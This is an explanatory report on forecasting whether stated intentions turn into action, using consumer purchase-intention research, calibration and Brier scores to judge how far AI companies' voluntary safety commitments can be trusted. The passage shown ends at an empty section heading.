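# How well companies' stated intentions predict what they do, and what this implies for AI safety commitments

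## What it means to predict whether a company will keep a commitment

Companies regularly say they will do something, such as build a factory or cut their emissions, and later do it, do only part of it, or quietly drop it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made promises about safety, including to test new models for dangerous abilities and publish what they find. Hardly any law required this when they first promised it, so governments and the public have had to decide how far to rely on the companies' word.

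To predict whether a company will keep a commitment, an outsider estimates the probability that it will do what it said by the date it gave. Treating the promise as certain to be kept, or as meaningless, throws away information. Market researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1940s, because many people who tell a survey that they will buy a car never buy one. Their methods depend on a few terms and on a strict standard for what counts as keeping a promise.

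### What counts as keeping the promise

An AI company might promise to publish a safety report with each new model, describing the tests it ran and the results. This promise is a stated intention, which is anything a person or firm says it plans or expects to do, whether in a survey or in public. It is also a commitment, which is a company's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, a specific thing. A commitment is voluntary if no law requires it, but that can change. Some US states now have safety laws for the most advanced models, and *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) defends these laws.

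An expectation is an estimate of how likely an act is, whereas an intention is a plan to do it. The company's head of policy may fully intend to publish a report, while the engineers who have to write it see a 60% chance of finishing it in time. Warshaw and Davis (1984) drew this distinction in *Disentangling behavioral intention (BI) and behavioral expectation (BE)* and argued that expectations predict behavior better. Later evidence is mixed. The US National Cancer Institute, reviewing research on health behavior, cites some pooled analyses that found a small advantage for expectations when the behavior was difficult or frowned upon, and others that found no difference. People are bad at foreseeing how their circumstances will change, so their expectations often resemble their plans.

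*Forecasting Elections* finds that asking people who they think will win predicts an election better than asking them how they will vote. Their answers about who would win were as informative as if each person had polled twenty friends. Similarly, a company's staff and suppliers may know things that its press office leaves out.

A company complies if it does what the commitment originally said, by the original date. If it rewrites the promise a month before the next release, it is still judged by the old text. That text can be hard to apply. Psychologists who compare intentions with behavior require the two to match in action, target, context and time, as the National Cancer Institute explains. Someone who intends "to drive safely" may still not wear a seat belt. The imaginary safety report raises a question about each of the four: whether a two-page summary counts as a report, whether an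 upgraded version is a "new model", whether the promise covers models that only the company's own staff use, and whether a report published three weeks after the model still counts.

The choice of what to predict can by itself determine whether a company counts as having kept a commitment. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the first major set of AI safety promises, applied its clauses about particular models only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. A signatory could therefore release a weaker model without any report and still not break its commitments.

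Outsiders also see only part of what a company does. Disclosed compliance is compliance they can confirm from published evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the 2023 promises using only material the companies had published. A company scored 1 if the search found enough documentation to show that it had taken the action being scored, and 0 otherwise. A 0 could therefore mean that the company had done nothing or that it had done the work without disclosing it.

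Actual and disclosed compliance are nearly the same for a promise to publish a safety report, because publishing is the promised act. The report can still omit promised contents. Wang and colleagues broke the 2023 promise on public reporting into seven parts, including the model's limitations and its safety evaluations. The two measures can differ widely for a promise to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model), since a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company secures its weights, and a 50% chance that it publishes proof if it does. The probability of disclosed compliance is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A forecaster has to specify which of the two probabilities they are giving.

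### From a promise to a probability

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI companies have released twenty models under promises like this one and published the report on time for eight. The twenty releases are a reference class, the past cases that the forecaster compares with the new one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, here 8 in 20, or 40%.

Whoever makes the prediction has to choose which past cases to base it on. If this company published on time for four of its last five models, its own record gives a probability of 80%. Five cases are little evidence, but the other releases came from companies that may be quite unlike it. Similarly, in medicine, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that a risk model built in hospitals where a disease is common can overestimate the risk in places where it is rare.

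The wording of a promise may improve on a prediction made from the base rate alone. Suppose that the company wrote "we will publish" in ten of the twenty cases and "we aim to publish" in the other ten, and that reports appeared on time in six of the first ten and two of the second. The wording then has some discrimination, meaning that it helps separate companies that will act from those that won't.

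A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone who takes companies at their word might give a 90% chance to every commitment that says "will" and a 50% chance to every one that says "aim to". If companies keep 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, this forecaster's estimates are 30 points too high for both.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines both properties in one number. For each case, take the forecast as a fraction, subtract the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result; then average over all cases. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the formula as

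BS = (1/n) Σ (x − y)²

where x is the forecast, y the outcome and n the number of cases. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For the "will" group, the six kept promises each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the four broken ones (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which averages to 0.33. Every case in the "aim to" group contributes 0.25. The overall score is 0.29.

| Forecasting rule | "We will publish" | "We aim to publish" | Brier score |
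|---|---|---|---|
| Take the company at its word | 90% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Give everyone the base rate | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Take the company at its word, minus 30 points | 60% | 20% | 0.20 |

Taking the companies' wording at face value gives a worse Brier score than ignoring it and forecasting the base rate for every promise. The wording is still informative, because a forecaster who lowers the probability it implies by 30 points for every promise beats the base rate. A forecast that cannot beat the base rate adds nothing, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the same test for whether a forecast is "useful". Forecasters can also expect a worse Brier score if they report anything other than their honest best estimate, whereas companies face no such penalty when they announce their plans.

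### Why bias is easier to fix than noise

A little algebra shows where the improvement came from. Within a group that receives forecast p and has true frequency q, the average squared error equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). For the "will" group that is 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.33 as before. Averaging over groups and rearranging, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives

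Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − q)². It measures how bad the calibration is, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination by how far the groups' frequencies spread around the base rate, and a higher value improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. In the example, the score is again 0.09 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.29. Subtracting 30 points from each forecast reduces the reliability term to zero and doesn't change the other two.

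If four of the eight reports had instead come from companies that wrote "will" and four from companies that wrote "aim to", the wording would not help predict which companies report. Taking companies at their word would then score 0.37. The best possible rescaling of their promises would assign every company 40% and score 0.24, the same as the base rate.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove in general that recalibration can repair the reliability term but cannot restore lost information. In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster says 50% every time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.16 worse than that of a forecaster who gives each half its correct probability. The only way to close that gap is to find out which half each case belongs to.

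Real forecasts can also have the opposite fault, ranking people well but misstating their risk. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of heart disease risk that researchers compared on two million British patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, each ranking a random patient who developed the disease above a random patient who did not about 77% of the time. But one overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model. When a model's estimates are generally too high, Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting with a single shift to all of them.

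The same can be true of people's statements about themselves. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, used a survey that asked young Americans in fall 1973 what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Of the 1,929 men who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses, 16% were taking them a year later, compared with 3% of the 6,972 who did not expect to. Men who said "yes" were therefore about five times as likely to be taking the courses, but about five in six of them were not. It is sensible to read a "yes" like this as a 16% chance.

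That correction would make no sense for another question in the same survey, where 80% of the men who said they expected to be working were working. Correcting for a bias helps only if the bias is consistent, and a discount learned from one kind of promise may be badly wrong for another. AI commitments also provide little data for estimating a discount. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases where the event happened and 200 where it did not for drawing a precise calibration curve, and the 2023 White House commitments had 16 signatories. With so few, an outsider can perhaps estimate one rough discount but should not trust anything more precise.

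Some of the gap between promises and actions involves no dishonesty or self-deception. Manski considers people who know their exact chances of acting and answer yes or no according to which outcome is more likely. If each person has a 51% chance of acting, all of them truthfully answer yes, but only about half of them act. At best, then, a "yes" means "more likely than not". A stated probability would be much more informative, but companies do not usually give one when they promise something such as a safety report.

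### Who is speaking, and to whom

How much a statement reveals also depends on the speaker's reasons for making it. Stated intentions reach forecasters in four main forms.

| Statement | Who speaks | Who hears it | What a false statement costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey answer | A consumer, or a manager answering for a firm | The researchers, who usually publish only totals | Almost nothing |
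| Internal plan | Managers with budgets | Colleagues and the board | Wasted money and the managers' standing |
| Public announcement | Executives or the press office | Customers, staff, investors and rivals | Reputation, and possibly a lawsuit if it misled investors |
| Pledge to a government | Usually the chief executive | Officials, and the public if they release the text | Official goodwill, and a greater risk of binding rules |

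"False" here means that the speaker did not believe the statement when making it, so the many sincere plans that fail do not count as false. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, describes someone who plans to replace a car within six months but then loses a job or finds that the manufacturer has delayed the new model. A survey respondent like this had little reason to lie or to think hard before answering. An internal plan usually has more thought and money behind it, which would make it the best evidence of the four if outsiders could see it.

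A company that publicly announces a commitment gets praise that day but has to do the work later, perhaps under different management. Breaking a pledge made to a government ought to have worse consequences, because governments are powerful, but officials do not always impose any. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 promises included no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, doubted at the time how much force the promises would have without legislation. When six companies signed a new set in September 2026, President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

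Outsiders can't judge whether a company has kept a commitment if they haven't read its text, and sometimes the text is not public. Earlier that month, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the framework as a confidential process.

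Four sets of AI commitments supply the cases for comparison:

- White House 2023: eight promises on safety, security and public trust, which seven companies made in July 2023 and nine more joined later.
- Seoul 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at an international summit and which center on published safety frameworks.
- The companies' own safety frameworks: policies stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
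- White House 2026: a one-page accord that, as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported, calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

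## From buying plans to sales forecasts, 1940s to 2010

In 1945 the US Federal Reserve Board sponsored a survey of household savings that included questions about which cars and appliances people planned to buy. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center repeated it every year. The Census Bureau began its own survey of buying intentions in 1959, and France, West Germany and the United Kingdom collected similar data. Households can put off buying a car or a refrigerator, so sales of these goods swing in ways that income alone does not explain. Economists hoped to predict these swings from people's stated plans.

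In the mid-1950s, a committee of consultants evaluated the Michigan survey for the Federal Reserve, and a dispute followed over whether to rely on buying plans or on broader attitudes, such as optimism. *Observing attitudes intentions and expectations*, a history of these programs, concludes that neither approach succeeded. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, Juster (1966) reached much the same conclusion about the record up to then, and attributed the problem to the people who answered "no".

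### Why so many buyers had no plan

Juster wrote the share of all households that buy, x, as a weighted average:

x = pr + (1 − p)s

Here p is the share of households that report a plan to buy (the "intenders"), r is the share of intenders who later buy, and s is the share of non-intenders who do. Both r and s are conversion rates, the share of people giving a certain answer who then act.

Suppose that 10% of households plan to buy a car and half of them do, while 8% of the other households buy one too. The share of all households that buy a car, x, is then 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.08, or 12.2%. Households that didn't plan to buy are much less likely to do so, but they make 59% of the purchases because there are nine times as many of them.

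Now suppose business picks up and 10% of non-intenders buy instead of 8%. Sales rise by about 15%, to 14% of households, even if the number of people reporting a plan stays the same. A forecast based on the number of plans would miss the whole increase. Juster found that non-intenders accounted for most purchases and for most of the variation in purchase rates over time. A count of plans can therefore forecast sales well only if non-intenders tend to buy more when more people report plans.

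Juster's explanation was that people asked about their plans judge how likely they are to buy, and say "yes" if the chance seems high enough. A household with a 30% chance of buying and one with a 1% chance both say "no". If the first household's chance rises to 40%, that household will probably still say "no".

### The 11-point probability scale

To fix this, Juster and the Census Bureau asked people how likely they were to buy. An earlier survey of 97 households had used a 0-to-10 card labeled "Plan-o-meter", but it asked how firm people's plans were, so anyone without a plan presumably answered zero. In Juster and the Census Bureau's pilot with 192 households near Detroit, too many people chose 5, probably because "50-50" was the only number among the verbal descriptions on the card. The cluster at 5 disappeared in the next version, which gave a number for every point, from "no chance,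 almost no chance (1 in 100)" at 0, through "some possibility (3 in 10)" at 3, to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)" at 10.

The main experiment began in July 1964 with about 800 households that had just answered the Census Bureau's usual questions about buying plans. Interviewers went back to most of them a few days later with the new scale, and again in January 1965 to find out what they had bought. The analysis left out households that answered the scale late.

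The remaining households had bought 67 cars. Those that had said they would definitely, probably or maybe buy one within a year made 37% of the purchases, those that had answered "don't know" made 15%, and those that had said "no" made 48%. So most of the purchases came from households that had reported no plan, if "don't know" counts as no plan.

The scale was most useful for distinguishing among the 300 non-intenders, 11% of whom bought a car. Of the 180 who gave a zero probability for all three periods (the next six, twelve and twenty-four months), 8 bought one, or about 4%. Of the 120 who gave a higher number for at least one period, 24 did, or 20%. The stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the difference between car buyers and non-buyers as the stated plans did. Once Juster accounted for the probabilities, the plans had no detectable additional predictive value.

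The scale worked less well for people who already had plans to buy. Their six-month probabilities had little or no relation to who bought, although a strike at car plants in the fall of 1964 may have blurred the results. The scale also worked less well for household appliances than for cars. Stated intentions were not always too optimistic. The average stated chance of buying a car within six months was 12%, but 17% of people bought one, even with the strike. Juster could not say whether people underestimated their chances because of the scale's wording or because of something common to all such questions.

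This experiment compared households over a single six-month period, but the government wanted to know whether sales would rise or fall from one year to the next. According to the history of the federal surveys, the later work on purchase probabilities was among the approaches that failed.

### Morrison's model: error, change and bias

Juster's scale was designed to get better answers. In a 1979 article, *Purchase intentions and purchase behavior*, the marketing scholar Donald Morrison modeled how people's answers relate to their later purchases. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) describes the model's three components: people report their intentions with error, their intentions change after the survey, and the average answer may be too high or too low.

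In the model, each person has a true intention, a probability of buying that the survey measures with error. Someone whose true intention is 30% answers on a scale from 0 to 10 as if they had tossed a coin ten times, with a 30% chance of heads on each toss, and reported the number of heads, so they don't always choose 3. This is the binomial part of the model. The other part is the beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how true intentions vary across the population. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is m = α/(α + β).

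For someone who answers x on a scale from 0 to n, the best estimate of the true intention is

(α + x) / (α + β + n)

which is the same as

w × (x/n) + (1 − w) × m, where w = n/(n + α + β)

This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves the estimate from the person's own answer toward the population average. For example, if α = 1 and β = 4, the average true intention is 20%. On Juster's scale, n = 10, so w is two-thirds. A person who answers 10 gets an estimate of 11/15, or 73%, and a person who answers 0 gets 1/15, or 7%. Juster had noticed that extreme answers need this adjustment because a household that reports certainty can be wrong in only one direction.

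The weight w should equal the correlation between two sets of answers when researchers ask the same people the same question twice, before anyone's true intention changes. Researchers should therefore shrink less reliable answers more. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, repeated questions about product concepts in this way and found the level of reliability expected under the model.

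People's intentions can also change, for example when a car breaks down or someone loses a job. Morrison assumed that each person has the same probability, ρ, of replacing their true intention with a new one drawn at random from the population. If ρ is 25%, the person who answered 10 has a 75% chance of keeping an intention that averages 73% and a 25% chance of getting a new one that averages 20%. Together these give an estimate of 60%. The same calculation raises the estimate for the person who answered 0 from 7% to 10%.

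Neither step changes the population average, which is still 20%. If only 15% of people end up buying, the last step subtracts the bias of 5 percentage points from everyone's estimate.

| | Answers 0 | Answers 5 | Answers 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken literally | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| After allowing for error | 7% | 40% | 73% |
| After allowing for changes of mind | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| After subtracting the bias | 5% | 30% | 55% |

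A forecaster using this model would expect that some people who said they had no chance of buying will buy, and that many who said they were certain to buy will not. The corrections don't change how people rank by likelihood of buying and, like any recalibration, give the same forecast for any two people who gave the same answer.

In the last row of the table, the chance of buying rises in a straight line, by 5 percentage points for each extra point on the scale. Kalwani and Silk found that a straight line fitted the data for durable goods. For branded packaged goods, they found a threshold, with a different relationship on either side of it. They suspected that the sources of systematic error differ between the two kinds of purchase.

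### When "yes" and "no" are not equally stable

Morrison's assumption that everybody is equally likely to have a change of mind is convenient but not very plausible. A person who plans to buy a car might stick to the plan while a person with no plan is at the mercy of an old engine. Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures*, let intenders and non-intenders change their minds at different rates. In the notation used above, the predicted share of buyers becomes

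m × [1 + (ρN − ρI) × d × (1 − m)]

where ρN and ρI are the probabilities that a non-intender and an intender switch to a new true intention. The term d measures how divided the population is. It would be 0 if everyone had the same chance of buying and 1 if everyone were certain to buy or certain not to. For a beta distribution it equals 1/(α + β + 1).

If the two rates are equal, the bracket equals 1 and the average stays at m, as in Morrison's model. If non-intenders switch more often than intenders, more people move up than down. With ρN at 50%, ρI at 20%, and the earlier values of α and β (so m is 20% and d is one-sixth), the prediction rises only slightly, to 20.8%.

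The formula also limits how wrong the average can be. The difference between the two rates must be between −1 and 1, so in this example the share of buyers must be between 17.3% and 22.7%. In a more divided population, with the same average but d at one-half, the range would be 12% to 28%. Bemmaor calculated such limits for several sets of data and found them consistent with the proportions that actually bought. However, the limits depend on the model, which doesn't account for everyone overstating their intentions in the same way, or for a recession that changes everyone's plans at once.

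### What yes-or-no answers can reveal

Manski took a more cautious approach, with no assumption about how true intentions vary across the population. If people know their exact chances and answer with the likelier outcome, as in the earlier 51% example, then somewhere between half and all of those who say "yes" will act, and somewhere between none and half of those who say "no". If a share q of the population says "yes", the share that acts must lie between

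q/2 and (1 + q)/2

This range is always 50 percentage points wide, even if everyone is perfectly honest and well informed. In the car example, where 10% of households reported a plan, it runs from 5% to 55%. The actual figure of 12.2% falls inside it, but so would almost any plausible figure for car sales. Bemmaor's limits are much narrower because they depend on assumptions about how intentions are distributed that a yes-or-no question cannot confirm.

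Demographers had often treated gaps between intentions and behavior as mistakes that needed explaining. In a 1970 US survey, 40.5% of women said they intended to have more children, and 34% had one within five years. The researchers suggested that the women had failed to foresee how unfavorable the times would be. Manski argued that a gap of this size needs no such explanation, since good predictions would be consistent with anywhere from 20% to 70% of the women having a child in that period.

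The bounds can still help detect answers that were not good predictions. Among the young men mentioned earlier, 17% expected to take a vocational course, so at least 9% should have taken one, but only 5% did. Among women who said they intended to have their next child within two years, 41% had one, below the minimum of 50%. A single unexpected event that affected many people could produce results like these even if everyone had predicted well, but Manski could not think of an obvious one for the vocational courses. The same men's answers about academic courses were within the bounds, with 43% expecting to take them and 33% doing so.

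Asking people for a probability removes the problem in principle. If they know their chances of acting and report them, the average answer equals the share who will act, without the 50-point range. In practice, Juster's respondents were off by 5 points.

### Conversion rates for old and new products

A simple forecast needs none of these models. A company that surveyed households about buying a car last year can calculate what share of intenders and non-intenders bought one. As long as those two rates are stable, it can apply them to this year's answers. If the rates were the 50% and 8% of the earlier example and 12% of households now report a plan, the forecast is that 0.12 × 0.50 + 0.88 × 0.08, or about 13%, of households will buy.

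A new product has no conversion rates from earlier years, so forecasters borrow rates from similar products or use an industry norm. Linda Jamieson and Frank Bass described a range of these norms in 1989. As an invented example, suppose the norm is that 70% of people who say they will "definitely" buy do so, along with 30% of those who say "probably" and 5% of everyone else. If 10% answer "definitely" and 20% "probably", the forecast is 7% + 6% + 3.5%, or 16.5%. If only 40% of the "definitely" group buy this particular product, the forecast is 3 points too high, and the company could not tell from the survey answers.

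Companies still widely used purchase intentions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this may be because intentions are cheap to collect and easy for managers to understand. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, compared four models and concluded that forecasters need a scale to convert stated intentions into true ones. They also recommended asking for probabilities.

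### Are intentions better than past sales?

Intentions may not help a forecaster who already has last year's sales figures, even if they are strongly related to purchases. Few researchers had tested whether they do help. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with three data sets on cars and one on wireless telephone service. They chose products for which they expected intentions to be informative, mainly expensive purchases that people plan.

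The French car data came from a yearly panel of 2,190 to 2,890 people between 1977 and 1988. The Census Bureau supplied answers from 4,000 to 12,000 Americans a year between 1961 and 1965. A commercial survey covered about 130,000 respondents every six months from 1987 to 1989. A company sponsored surveys from 1993 to 1996 that asked separate groups of 100 people about their plans for wireless service over the next two, three, six or twelve months.

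The benchmark was an extrapolation of past sales. For cars, where Armstrong and colleagues found no significant trend, it simply repeated the last period's purchase rate. For wireless service, which was growing quickly, they added half of the past growth rate. Four methods had to beat it:

- Multiple intender groups: apply the last period's conversion rate for each possible answer.
- Intenders and non-intenders: do the same with only two groups, which loses detail but gives steadier rates.
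- Average intentions: take the average stated intention and subtract the last period's bias, following Morrison.
- Adjusted average intentions: use Bemmaor's formula, with switching rates estimated from the last period's conversion rates.

Each method's score was its average error divided by the error of a no-change forecast. A score of 0.67 means the method's error was one-third smaller than that of the no-change forecast.

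| Method | US cars, 1987–89 | US cars, 1961–65 | French cars | Wireless, 2 months | Wireless, 3 months | Wireless, 6 months | Wireless, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation of past sales | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Multiple intender groups | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Intenders and non-intenders | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
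| Average intentions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Adjusted average intentions | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Combination | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Every method beat extrapolation in every column. Three of the columns are based on only three or four forecasts each, so the consistent result across columns is more persuasive than any single figure.

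The last row shows the equally weighted average of the methods' forecasts. Across the seven columns, its error was about one-third smaller than extrapolation's. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions offset each other. If one forecast is 2 points too high and another is 1 point too low, their average is only half a point too high. The error of an average can never be larger than the average of the errors, so a combined forecast always does at least as well as a typical method in it. Here its error was 5.5% smaller than the typical method's.

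Bemmaor's formula alone did as well as the combination or slightly better throughout. But Armstrong and colleagues had no reason to expect that in advance, and averaging the methods is a reasonable choice for a forecaster who doesn't know which will be most accurate.

The one-third reduction was small in absolute terms because extrapolation was already quite accurate. About 20% of the French panel bought a car each year, and repeating the last figure missed by an average of 0.66 percentage points, or 3.3% of the number of buyers. The combination reduced that error to 2.3%. For wireless service, the error fell from 6–8% of the number of subscribers to about 3–5%.

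### A conflict nobody resolved

Myung-Soo Lee, B. Elango and Steven Schnaars made the only earlier comparison, in 1997, and got the opposite result. They compared forecasts based on past sales of cars and houses with forecasts based on buying plans collected by the Conference Board, a business research group, and found very little support for using the plans.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to find out why by swapping the methods. They applied their own average-intentions method to the Conference Board data, with and without adjusting for seasonal differences, and past sales still predicted better than intentions for all six series. Then they applied the earlier study's method, which compares percentage changes, to their own data, and intentions still predicted better. The two studies therefore disagreed because their data differed.

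They suggested several differences that might matter. The Conference Board allowed only "yes", "no" or "maybe" as answers. It surveyed about 3,000 households a month, few of which would buy a car or a house in the next six months, so chance could easily move the figures. It never went back to ask what those households had bought, so the sales figures came from trade and government publications. Armstrong and colleagues' data covered the intentions and purchases of the same people.

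That last difference may have favored intentions. In a panel of 2,500 people, a fifth of whom buy a car, sampling alone gives the measured purchase rate a standard error of 0.8 points, more than the 0.66 points by which extrapolation missed in France. Much of the variation to be predicted there may thus have been chance differences between one year's panel and the next. A panel that happens to contain more buyers will usually contain more people with plans to buy, which helps a forecast from intentions but not an extrapolation. Intentions would not have this advantage in a forecast of total French car sales.

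Answering the survey may also have made people more likely to follow through. Armstrong and colleagues could check both possibilities only for wireless service, where they had subscription figures from other households and from a firm that tracked the market. Intentions still beat extrapolation in that check, which makes the wireless result more convincing than the French one. But the researchers could not establish why the two studies disagreed.

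Both studies covered whole product categories. Neither tested whether intentions forecast a single brand's sales better than its past sales do, a task closer to predicting one company's behavior.

Armstrong and colleagues also noted that all four methods use past behavior to work out how far to trust the answers. The methods therefore cannot be used where no record of that behavior exists, and the results don't cover forecasts for new products. Deciding how far to discount AI companies' promises also requires a record of past behavior.

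### Predicting who will buy

The methods described so far give the same forecast for everyone who gave the same answer. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, built a model that also uses household characteristics, such as income, occupation and the age of the present car. In the model, true intention depends on these characteristics. For some people, the stated intention is the higher of their true intention and an unrelated answer, so the model allows only for overstatement. Whether the household buys depends on the same characteristics, any changes since the survey, and unobserved obstacles such as a product being out of stock.

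Sun and Morwitz fitted the model to 2,000 households that had stated their car-buying plans in late 1988, and used it to predict purchases by another 1,000 surveyed a year later. They did the same for personal computers, using surveys from 1986 and 1987. Households overstated their plans more for computers, which were then new and fashionable.

| Car sample | Actual buyers | Morrison's model | Bemmaor's model | Sun and Morwitz |
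|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 households that planned to buy | 42 | 38 | 52 | 43 |
| 905 households that did not | 9 | 114 | 43 | 10 |

The new model was clearly the most accurate, but the comparison seems to understate the accuracy of Morrison's. As applied here, Morrison's model predicted 152 buyers when there were 51. Its last step, subtracting the known bias, should have prevented that. In the first sample, 9.87% of households planned to buy and 5.01% bought, a bias of 4.86 points. Subtracting this from the 9.54% with plans in the second sample gives about 47 buyers, nearly as close to the actual number as the new model's 53. This subtraction would have been almost enough to predict total sales, so the extra information about households is more useful for predicting which of them will buy.

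These data also differ sharply from Juster's. Here 42 of the 51 buyers (82%) had reported a plan, compared with 37% in 1964. The share of purchases made by people without plans evidently varies widely between surveys, so a forecaster should measure it each time.

Sun and Morwitz also tried forecasting without data on past purchases. They assumed that household characteristics affect intentions and purchases equally, that true intentions do not change, and that the correlation between intention and purchase is 0.53, the average in a review of earlier studies. These forecasts were still better than those of the older models. However, they had also tried correlations of 0.15, 0.76 and 0.92, and reported the results for 0.53 because it gave the best predictions for both products. They needed the purchase data to know that. For a product with no sales history, they recommended running a small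 pilot study first or borrowing estimates from a closely related product.

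## When intentions predict behavior, and how asking changes it, 1988 to 2014

*The Theory of Reasoned Action* (Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw, 1988) pooled studies in which researchers asked people what they intended to do and later checked what they had done. Across 87 behaviors, the average correlation between intention and behavior was 0.53, the figure that gave Sun and Morwitz their best forecasts. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's answers predicted their behavior perfectly, and 0 that the answers didn't help predict it. The results varied widely, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.92.

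The psychologist Paschal Sheeran found the same average in 2002 by combining ten earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports that the ten meta-analyses together covered 422 studies and 82,107 people. Stated intentions clearly have some connection with behavior, but the average is of limited use to a forecaster who doesn't know whether a given case is closer to 0.15 or to 0.92.

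### What a correlation of 0.53 is worth

The square of 0.53 is 0.28, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behavior. Psychologists call that a large effect, but it is less useful for forecasting. If gym members' stated intentions had this correlation with their visits next month, using them to predict each member's visits would make the typical error only about 15% smaller than predicting the average for everyone.

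For yes-or-no behavior, a correlation is easier to understand as the percentages of intenders and non-intenders who act. If half of a group intends to act and half of it acts, a correlation of 0.15 means that 57.5% of intenders and 42.5% of non-intenders act. With a correlation of 0.92, those percentages are 96% and 4%.

The same correlation can also describe very different situations. In both groups below, half of the people say they intend to act.

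| | Intenders who act | Others who act | Everyone who acts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Group B | 53% | 7% | 30% | 0.50 |

In Group A, counting intentions would give the right total. In Group B, it would predict that 50% of people will act when only 30% do. A correlation measures discrimination but not this kind of bias, so a forecaster can't turn it into a probability without knowing the conversion rates or something equivalent.

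It also compares people with each other at one point in time. Juster's work on cars showed that answers can separate buyers from non-buyers quite well and still fail to predict whether sales will rise next year.

### Who fails to follow through

The rates for Group B come from Sheeran, who used studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening to look separately at people who intended to act and people who did not. In the median study, 47% of those who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. Prestwich and colleagues conclude that the gap between intentions and behavior comes mainly from people who mean to act and don't.

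This seems to contradict Juster, who found that most car purchases came from households with no plan to buy. The results differ because most people say they intend to exercise, but few households plan to buy a car in any given six months. With Sheeran's rates, people who fail to follow through outnumber those who act without intending to whenever more than about 13% of the group intends to act. In the earlier example, where 10% of households planned to buy, 5% of all households planned to but didn't, and 7.2% bought without a plan.

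A public commitment is a stated intention, so 47% is the more relevant figure for companies' commitments. But it comes from data on people's health habits, and there is no reason to expect the same number for companies.

People who report stronger intentions are somewhat more likely to act on them. Conner and Norman (2024), in *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act*, describe an earlier study of theirs that asked people on a seven-point scale whether they intended to get the recommended amount of exercise. Of those who answered 5, 28% did it, compared with 33% of those who answered 6 and 51% of those who answered 7, the strongest possible intention.

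Conner and Norman then asked how people at the top of the scale who act differ from those who don't. In one of their four new studies, 392 members of a university sports center said how strongly they intended to exercise there at least three times a week, and the center's swipe-card records showed how often they came. The whole group averaged 1.4 visits a week, while the 127 people with the strongest intentions averaged 2.9.

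All 127 people in that group had given the same answer, so it could not help predict who would come. Better predictors were how often they had come in the previous three weeks, how confident they were that they could do it, and how much they felt that people important to them thought they should. Together with their attitudes to exercise, these explained 41% of the variation in visits. Past behavior also predicted action among people with strong intentions in the other three studies, which covered bowel screening, starting to smoke and precautions against COVID-19. If all companies sign the same promise, their past behavior may likewise predict what they do better than their signatures.

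### Does changing an intention change behavior?

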